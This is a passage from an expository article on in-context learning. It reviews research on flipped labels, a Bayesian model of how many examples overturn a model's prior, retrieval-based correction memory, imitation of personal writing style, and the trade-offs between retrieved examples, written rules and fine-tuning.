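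Other kinds of fine-tuning can reverse the effect. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning models on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so they have to learn each symbol's meaning from the examples. Symbol-tuned models of every size followed swapped labels much better than instruction-tuned models did, even though symbol tuning had included no swapped labels.

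### Eight swapped examples and a small model

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The examples were random ones from the same dataset, not close matches to the query. These are some of the accuracies on SST-2, the film-review dataset:

| Model | No examples | 1 swapped | 2 swapped | 4 swapped | 8 swapped |
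|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 90.5% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.4% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.1% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.6% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

With eight examples whose labels were swapped, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the swapped label on 52.6% of SST-2 reviews and 51.6% of those in IMDB, another set of film reviews. Because there are only two labels, the remaining 47.4% and 48.4% of its answers were correct. The model did not consistently follow either its prior or the examples.

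Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples can't change what a label means to models of this size. The main evidence given is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task. But this rate, as defined, counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one. The swap changes every label, so no answer can match both, and the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the examples perfectly.

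The accuracies do support a weaker conclusion. With eight examples, the untuned Llama gave the swapped label 62.6% of the time, well above chance. Most of the models in the table were still losing accuracy quickly between four examples and eight, and because the test stops at eight, it doesn't show what their accuracy would have been with more examples. The untuned Llama also followed the swap more often than its instruction-tuned version on four of the five two-label tasks, which fits the comparison of PaLM with Flan-PaLM.

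A further problem is that the prompts contained an instruction to classify each review's sentiment as POS or NEG, followed by examples with the labels reversed. A model that gave the true label went against the examples but followed the instruction.

### How many examples does it take?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for this. They start from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and treat the prior as a starting point that each example shifts a little. For a prompt with N examples that all show the same unusual behaviour,

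log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

P(model follows the examples) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

The odds are the probability that the model follows the examples divided by the probability that it doesn't. The other terms are:

- b is the log odds with no examples. It is negative when the model would normally do something else, and a stronger prior makes it more negative.
- γ is the amount that the first example adds.
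- α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose value. If it were 0, every example would add as much as the first.

The full formula has one more term, for *activation steering*, in which researchers add numbers to a model's internal activations to push it towards a behaviour. That term is zero when researchers use only a prompt.

The model becomes more likely than not to follow the examples when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

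N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so the evidence grows with the square root of N. Suppose also that, without examples, a model with a strong prior has a 1% chance of giving the wanted answer and one with a weak prior has a 20% chance.

Strong prior: b = log(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.595, so N* ≈ 4.595² ≈ 21.1, or 22 examples

Weak prior: b = log(0.20/0.80) ≈ −1.386, so N* ≈ 1.386² ≈ 1.9, or 2 examples

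| Examples in the prompt | Strong prior | Weak prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 3% | 40% |
| 4 | 7% | 65% |
| 16 | 36% | 93% |
| 64 | 97% | over 99% |

The strong prior is 3.3 times as far from zero as the weak one, but it takes about 11 times as many examples to overturn, because later examples count for less. If every example counted as much as the first, five would be enough. The table also shows that a single example nearly triples the chance of the wanted answer under the strong prior, from 1% to almost 3%, but it can seem to do nothing because the user still gets the usual answer 97 times out of 100.

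Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 128 examples of how someone with a given personality, such as a narcissist, would answer yes/no questions. They fitted the formula's values to part of the results and predicted the rest with an average correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.96 on a flipped-label test with financial news, where the model needed substantially more examples than for the personalities. The larger Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personalities after only a few examples. Because the formula is fitted to averages, it predicts how often a model will follow the examples, not how it will answer a particular query.

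It also predicts that enough examples will bring the probability arbitrarily close to 100%, which is hard to reconcile with the gap that Kossen and colleagues saw levelling off. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar formula for models that learn an arbitrary network from the prompt, but adds a ceiling that can be below 100%. If ordinary tasks have a ceiling too, more examples won't help past some point. Models also don't follow Bayes' rule closely in general. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026), 14 models shifted their predictions only 9% to 43% as much as the rule requires after three inputs that broke the pattern so far.

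### Did the example have any effect?

If the model still gives its usual answer, the example may have made the correct answer more likely but not likely enough, or it may have had no effect. More examples of the same kind should help in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

Replacing the labels with nonsense words can show whether a model's training is outweighing the examples. If the model can learn "foo" and "bar" from a set of reviews but can't learn swapped labels from the same set, then it is using the examples, but its prior keeps it from learning the swap. Kossen and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern, in which models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than the usual ones but faster than swapped ones. If the model's probabilities are available, one can also check whether the example made the wanted answer any more likely. If shuffling the examples' labels doesn't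 change the output, the model probably isn't using those labels.

A third possibility is that the model can't do the task. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied models that take images as well as text. Shown a peacock edited to have three legs, such a model often answers that it has two. It may do so because of its prior about birds or because it can't count legs in a picture. To tell which, the researchers added solved examples to the prompt, half of them ordinary pictures and half altered ones where possible. With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on altered pictures across five tasks and only 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the examples had merely taught it the answer format, both should have improved. The model evidently could read the pictures, and its prior had been interfering.

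They then blocked the parts of the image that the model represented as something like "peacock". With no examples in the prompt, this raised Gemma-4 31B's accuracy at counting legs from 40.9% to 58.8%, and blocking the same number of random parts helped less. But examples didn't reliably help with counting 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no prior about animals could interfere and the counting itself was weak. The smallest models barely reacted when Wang and colleagues shuffled the examples' labels, which suggests they were hardly using the examples' content.

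A model that keeps giving its usual answer may no longer be able to tell which answer the user wants. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found evidence of this using instructions rather than examples. They fine-tuned models to take one side in everyday decisions, such as the individualist side over the collectivist one, and then told them to answer from the other side. As training went on, the models increasingly gave the trained answer regardless of the instruction. On most of the questions where this happened, they also failed when asked only to pick which of two answers expressed the other view. Fine-tuning on that recognition task alone restored much of their ability to follow the instruction.

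### Why one close example may not be enough

The shop's single cheerful review labelled "complaint" could reflect a mistake, an exception for one product or a rule about price. A reader with no other information would probably guess a mistake. If twenty cheerful reviews that mention price were all labelled "complaint", a mistake would be very unlikely. A few cheerful reviews that don't mention price, labelled "praise", would then show that the rule is about price.

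One very close example can sometimes have as much effect as many less similar ones. GPT-J usually copied a wrong label from an example identical to the query, whereas one random example with a swapped label left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 86.6% accuracy, compared with 92.1% after one correct example. The models and scoring methods differ, so this is only a rough comparison. A model can copy the answer from an identical example without working out a rule. With an example that is merely similar, it has to work out which shared features matter, and its prior can influence the answer more. The formula by Bigelow and colleagues counts examples but doesn't account for how close they are to the query.

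When a prompt has room for only a few examples, their position matters. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of examples with usual and swapped labels, and the models tended to follow whichever kind came later in the prompt. So an example that breaks the usual rule probably belongs just before the query. Telling the models about the swap also helped when there were few examples, but not when there were many.

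Explaining the reason for an unusual answer may also help. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models give less weight than untuned models to a brief statement that contradicts their training, but still accept a coherent passage that contradicts it. Those tests were about facts, so it's a guess that including the reason in an example would work better than giving only the label.

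Sometimes it is easier to request the format a model was trained on than to make it follow a different one. Models can stick to a format or writing style they learned in training, whatever the prompt shows them. Chat models in 2023, for instance, tended to add friendly explanation around the data a program needed. More recently, a developer used Kimi K2, an open model trained to call software tools in XML, with a library that formatted its prompts more like Markdown. The model kept getting the format wrong, and switching the library to XML fixed the problem immediately.

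## How far can retrieved examples customise an assistant?

A company might want its assistant to sort complaints by its own rules, or to draft emails the way one of its managers writes them. It could store corrections or examples of the behaviour it wants, retrieve the ones nearest to each new request and put them in the prompt. The model's weights don't change, a new correction takes effect at once, and anyone can read the store and delete a bad example. But this works only if the nearest stored example shows how the new request should be handled.

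Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022), in *MemPrompt*, built an early system of this kind around GPT-3. The model sometimes misread a question like "What word is similar to good?" and answered "wood", which only sounds similar. The system dealt with this in four steps:

1. Along with its answer, the model states how it understood the question, in this case as a request for a homophone.
2. The user explains that "similar to" means "with a similar meaning".
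3. The system stores the question and the correction.
4. When a later question is close enough to the stored one, the system adds the correction to it. Asked for a word similar to "surprised", GPT-3 then answers "amazed".

Users only need to know what they meant, not the right answer. The system retrieves a short instruction rather than a solved case, though the prompt also includes a few fixed examples of how to act on a correction.

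Madaan and colleagues compared this method with GPT-3 alone. On the word tasks, they also compared it with a version that filled the prompt with the most recent corrections, regardless of the question.

| Task | No memory | Recent corrections | Nearest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about words (synonyms, homophones and so on) | 37% | 80% | 98% |
| Unscrambling words | 77% | 91% | 90% |
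| Moral judgements, corrected with a category | 48.3% | not tested | 60.0% |
| Moral judgements, corrected in free text | 34.4% | not tested | 45.2% |

For the word tasks, the figures measure how often the model understood what the question asked for. When it did, its answer was nearly always right too. These tasks suit the method unusually well. There were only five kinds of word question and four kinds of scrambling, so the same few misunderstandings recurred. A program also played the user and took its corrections from the dataset, whereas real users would sometimes give vague or mistaken corrections.

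### A similar request that needs a different correction

The system depends on an assumption that Madaan and colleagues write as

xᵢ ~ xⱼ ⇔ fbᵢ ~ fbⱼ

where x is a question, fb is the feedback it needs, and ~ means "is similar to". The double arrow makes two claims: similar questions need similar feedback, and questions that need similar feedback are themselves similar. Both can fail on moral judgements.

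In one case, someone looks at a former girlfriend's Instagram page and is pleased to find her less pretty than she used to be. The search retrieved feedback from a case about looking at someone's social media, and the model judged the behaviour good. According to the dataset, the question was about judging people by their appearance, and the answer was "bad". The stored feedback was fine for the case it came from, but it was relevant here only to looking at the Instagram page, not to why the person was pleased.

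Two situations can need the same feedback but share almost no words. For example, one person fills in a false time sheet at work, and another tells their parents they are studying when they are at a party. Both are lying to authority, but an ordinary search is unlikely to match the two cases.

To get around this, Madaan and colleagues trained a small model to guess what feedback a new question needs, then searched the stored feedback for the closest match to the guess. On the free-text task, GPT-3 scored 34.4% without memory, 38.5% with an ordinary search and 45.2% with this method, so the ordinary search had produced less than half of the gain.

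They also examined a sample of cases in which the model's stated understanding didn't match the dataset's. In 18% of them, the search had retrieved irrelevant feedback. In another 50%, the model had focused on an unimportant detail, and bad retrieval was the cause in 30% of those. Bad retrieval therefore contributed to about a third of the sample. A further 30% of the sample weren't really errors, because the model had given the right understanding in other words. Excluding these, bad retrieval contributed to nearly half of the errors.

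All of this was for one user at a time. In a store that a whole company shares, two people can use the same words and want different things, so even an identical question may need different feedback.

### Writing like a particular person

A user can correct a misunderstanding with one sentence, but few people could describe their own writing style well enough for someone else to reproduce it. Samples of their writing seem the natural solution. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 400 ordinary writers of news articles, work emails, forum posts and blogs.

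GPT-4.1 summarised a text by each author. Another model was given the summary and five random samples of the author's writing, and had to recreate the text in the author's style. Six models did this for about 40,000 texts each. Programs trained on the authors' real writing then evaluated the results. One picked the most likely authors of a text, and another predicted whether two texts had the same author. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

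| Type of text | Right author in top five: no samples | Five samples | Author's real text | Judged same author: no samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 97.4% |
| Emails | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% | 86.0% | 96.4% |
| Forum posts | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% | 53.3% | 65.9% |
| Blogs | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% | 10.4% | 21.3% |

The high scores for news are weak evidence that the model imitated style, because the programs recognised the right journalist almost as often when the model was given none of that journalist's writing. This is probably because journalists stick to their subjects and the summary revealed the subject. The samples made the most difference to emails. On blogs they doubled both scores, but the second program still rejected almost four out of five texts.

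GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, was harder to fool. It classed 54% of Gemini's emails and about 20% of its other texts as human. For GPT-4o's news articles, the figure was less than 0.1%, though Wang and colleagues suspect that the detector is better at spotting text from OpenAI's models than from others.

Going from two to ten samples changed the scores very little. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made it harder for the program to identify the author. Averaged over three models, the share of emails with the right author in the top five fell from 69.3% with random samples to 36.0% with same-topic ones. The share fell from 35.4% to 16.6% for forum posts and from 43.9% to 22.1% for blogs. That is roughly what the models scored with no samples. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on a single topic show too little of the author's range.

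This is a problem for retrieval, since a similarity search would tend to pick samples on the same topic. However, a third measure, which compared word choice and sentence patterns with the author's usual ones, hardly changed. It matched 70.0% of emails to the right author with same-topic samples and 72.1% with random ones, so it's uncertain how much of the style the models lost. Samples of similar length to the new text also had mixed results. They raised the share of forum posts that passed as human from 10.9% to 51.5%, but lowered the match in word choice and sentence patterns from 71.8% to 56.6%. No human readers judged the texts, and all six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

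### Are retrieved examples better than fixed ones?

An early comparison with real personal data involved one user, who had the motor neurone disease ALS and typed by eye movement. To save effort, the user could type only the first letter of each word, such as "siltr" for "sweet i love that robin", and a model would suggest the full sentence. Tomanek, Cai and Venugopalan (2023), in *Parameter Efficient Tuning Allows Scalable Personalization of LLMs for Text Entry*, had 630 of the user's past phrases to customise a model of 8 billion weights, and tested it on 224 later ones. They counted a success when the exact sentence was among the model's top five suggestions.

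| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| No personal data | 22.5% |
| Four random past phrases in the prompt | 22.0% |
| Four hand-written examples with names of the user's contacts | 21.9% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 26.5% |
| Four nearest past phrases in the prompt | 30.3% |
| Prompt tuning | 38.8% |

Fixed examples did not help here, and retrieved ones beat fine-tuning by about eight phrases. The fine-tuned model tended to overuse names from the user's past conversations. *Prompt tuning*, which did best, leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead learns ten artificial tokens to place before every input. These tokens can be trained on all 630 phrases, while retrieval adds only four to the prompt.

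Tomanek and colleagues also tried prompt tuning on lines spoken by ten film characters. It improved results for four characters, worsened them for four and made no difference for two. The model already did much better on film dialogue without customisation, so it had less to gain.

Retrieval was less successful in *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models can tell which of two answers a particular person would prefer. The people were 50 celebrities, whose preferences GPT-4 guessed from what is publicly known about them. For example, Halle Berry was expected to prefer a ketogenic answer to a question about healthy versions of famous dishes. Whether given two retrieved examples of a celebrity's preferences or two fixed ones, four models of 1 to 8 billion weights did about as well as guessing, with every score between 0.47 and 0.51 (guessing gives 0.5).

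So we can't use this test to judge which way of choosing examples is better, because the models apparently couldn't use the examples at all, however relevant they were. Training helped somewhat. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models on other celebrities' preferences, with two examples before each question, and it then scored 0.59 for people not included in that training, compared with 0.54 after the same training without examples. A written description of the person did better still, at 0.65, but GPT-4 had drawn on the person's identity to write it, which wouldn't be possible for an ordinary user.

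### A written summary of the user

Someone's past choices can also go into a single summary that the assistant reads with every request. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression*, compared summaries with retrieval on two tasks, with 200 users each. In one, the model had to file a news article under the category the user would choose. In the other, it had to predict a user's 1-to-5 rating of a product from the text of their review.

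The model itself wrote each user's summary, which contained a description of the user's preferences, some rules and a few examples. It tested a draft on some of the user's past choices, rewrote it to fix the mistakes, and kept the new version only if it did no worse.

| What the prompt contains | Approximate length in tokens | Right news category | Average error in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0 | 64.5% | 0.500 |
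| Nearest past item | 100 | 69.5% | 0.415 |
| 5 nearest items | 500 | 76.5% | 0.285 |
| 20 nearest items | 2,000 | 79.0% | 0.250 |
| Summary | 250 | 74.5% | 0.455 |
| The whole history | 18,800 | 71.5% | 0.280 |

On news categories, the summary did about as well as five retrieved items, and the difference could easily be chance. On ratings, it gave only a small part of the improvement that retrieval gave. Yoon and colleagues argue that a summary can state how someone sorts their news ("files political stories under politics, not culture") but can't convey exactly how harshly they rate. Several of the user's reviews, with their ratings, show that harshness directly.

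They also removed parts of the summary to see which mattered. Removing the rules lowered accuracy on news categories by 4.5 points, the largest drop on that task. Removing the examples raised the error on ratings by 0.035, the largest increase on that task. This fits their explanation, but the differences are small, and all the results come from one model with about 7 billion weights.

### When hundreds of examples fit in the prompt

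Early models could read only a few examples at once, so choosing the right ones mattered a lot. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025) measured how the effect of selection changes in prompts with up to about 2,000 examples. On BANKING77, a set of bank customers' messages, retrieving one example instead of picking it at random raised accuracy by 51.5 points. With 1,500 examples, the gain was only 4.9 points. In the longest prompts, random selection was never more than 5 points less accurate than retrieval on any of their five classification datasets.

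This isn't surprising. BANKING77 has 77 categories, so 1,500 random messages include about 19 from each on average, and one of them is probably similar to the query. The retrieved set also became more like a random one as it grew, because the search matched messages by shared words, and when it ran out of matches, a program filled the remaining places at random.

A fixed set is also more practical because the system can process it once and reuse the result for every request, whereas a retrieved set needs processing each time. The order of examples mattered less in long prompts, except when they were grouped by category. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 examples this way, accuracy on a dataset with 151 categories fell by 25.7 points.

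Accuracy hardly changed when distant examples could no longer attend to one another but the query could still attend to all of them. The model seems to find the relevant examples in the prompt instead of combining all the examples into a general rule. If so, a long prompt doesn't get rid of the misleading neighbour, because the model now does the selecting that the search program did before.

These results are mostly from models with about 7 billion weights. In a single run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model, accuracy stopped improving well before 3,000 examples, which suggests that stronger models need fewer examples on easy sorting tasks. Adding more examples can also make results worse. Yoon and colleagues' model did better on news categories with five retrieved items than with the user's whole history, although the difference was only ten users out of 200.

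### What fine-tuning adds

Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, compared retrieval with fine-tuning on seven tasks from LaMP, the benchmark that also supplied the news and rating tasks for Yoon and colleagues. They trained an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, for each task. The retrieval condition put four of the user's most similar past records in the prompt. These are the results for the four tasks with a single right answer:

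| Task | Neither | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two papers did the user cite? | 50.0% | 54.9% | 53.6% | 71.6% |
| Tagging films | 13.6% | 27.8% | 46.8% | 54.7% |
| News categories | 25.6% | 54.2% | 64.6% | 74.1% |
| Product ratings | 43.7% | 64.8% | 71.2% | 78.4% |

The other three tasks were writing headlines, paper titles and tweets. Fine-tuning also beat retrieval on these, and combining the two gave the best results on all seven tasks.

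But the fine-tuning used other people's records, so the adapter learned how the task works, such as which tags exist and what a typical title looks like. Only the retrieved records contained information about the user. That explains why fine-tuning alone was barely better than guessing on citations, which depend on what the particular researcher has cited before. Fine-tuning still seems to have taught the model how to use the retrieved records. Similarly, in the celebrity experiment, the model could use examples of a person's preferences only after training on other people's.

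Geyko and colleagues then trained a second adapter on each user's own history, and tested it on users with long histories. Film tagging improved from 36.1% to 48.8%. An adapter trained on another user's history added only 1.2 points, so most of the improvement came from learning about the user. But the eight users with at least 100 records gained 17 points on average, while groups with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4. Personal training changed little on the other six tasks, and made the results slightly worse on two of them.

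Training an adapter for each user is more practical than it used to be. An iPhone 17 Pro trained the film-tagging adapters in a median of three minutes per user, and they were about as good as adapters trained on a server. Training on a history of 405 product reviews took under two hours and used about half a battery charge.

This is consistent with the result for the eye typist, where retrieval beat fine-tuning. In that comparison, fine-tuning adjusted a whole model using 630 phrases from one person, after the model had already been trained on the general task. Bertsch and colleagues likewise found that with a small number of examples, putting them in the prompt generally worked better than training an adapter on them. On most of their datasets, the best results came from fine-tuning the full model on far more examples than the prompt could hold.

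### How often can retrieval be wrong and still pay?

An invented case shows how reliable a search has to be. Suppose an assistant gets 75% of requests right with no example, 90% with an example that fits and 30% with one that misleads. If m is the share of retrieved examples that mislead,

accuracy = 0.90 × (1 − m) + 0.30 × m = 0.90 − 0.60m

Retrieval improves on the assistant's 75% accuracy without examples only if fewer than a quarter of the retrieved examples are misleading. Accuracy is 84% when one example in ten is misleading, but it falls to 66% when four in ten are, and the assistant would then do better without the store. A misleading example lowers accuracy by 45 percentage points and a fitting one raises it by only 15, so it takes three fitting examples to make up for one misleading one.

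In general, retrieval breaks even at

m* = (accuracy with a fitting example − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with a fitting example − accuracy with a misleading one)

A better model can lower this limit. If the assistant already gets 88% right with no example and the other two figures stay the same, the limit drops from 25% to about 3%, because a good example can add very little. If the better model is also less affected by bad examples, and still gets 80% right with one, the limit is 20%.

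Real searches can easily be near such limits. When Rashid and Kellis searched records of household chores, the nearest record had the wrong type of procedure for 25% of queries. That figure isn't m, because a wrong procedure won't always mislead the model, but it shows that a 25% limit isn't generous.

It helps to retrieve an example only when it closely matches the request, as Madaan and colleagues' system did. Suppose 30% of the nearest examples would mislead, and an assistant that used all of them would get 72% of requests right. With a cut-off on the similarity score, 60% of requests still get an example, and only 10% of those examples mislead. The assistant then gets 84% of requests with an example right and 75% of those without, or 80.4% overall. This only works if a high score means a better fit. The Instagram case and the planted decoys in the maths searches both had close matches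 that were wrong.

The average also hides which requests get worse answers. At the break-even point, the assistant gets as many requests right as it would without retrieval, but a quarter of the requests now have only a 30% chance of a right answer. These are likely to be unusual requests that resemble common ones but need different treatment.

### Choosing between examples, a rule and fine-tuning

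If the wanted behaviour can be described in a sentence, it makes sense to try that sentence before adding examples. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to a 2025 model without built-in reasoning, advises that one firm, clear sentence is almost always enough to correct unwanted behaviour. This is a developer's advice about its own product, not a measured result, but Madaan and colleagues' corrections were also single sentences, and they worked very well on the word tasks. The shop that wants every review mentioning price filed as a complaint can state that rule directly. With twenty examples instead, the model would have to infer the rule, and a strong prior might still override it. A written rule also applies to every request without having to be retrieved. However, it can fail on exceptions that nobody foresaw, and the agents that stored overly general rules performed worse as a result.

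Examples are more useful for things that are hard to describe, like how strictly someone rates products, or for details the model can't know, like the phrases a person often uses. If a varied set of examples fits in the prompt, using the same set for every request is simpler than retrieval and can be nearly as good for sorting tasks. Retrieval helps more when the store is too large for that, or when each request depends on a few specific records. Anthropic's advice to vary the examples matters particularly for writing, where a reader will notice borrowed phrases. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that more samples, or more similar ones, will bring an imitation much closer to the author's style.

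Fine-tuning makes sense when there are many records of the same task, even if they come from other people. The store is still useful after fine-tuning, since retrieval improved the fine-tuned model on all seven LaMP tasks. Training on one person's records seems worthwhile mainly when that person has a hundred or more records and habits that differ from other people's. Fine-tuning is poorly suited to preferences that change often, because each change requires retraining, whereas a user can edit a stored correction in seconds.
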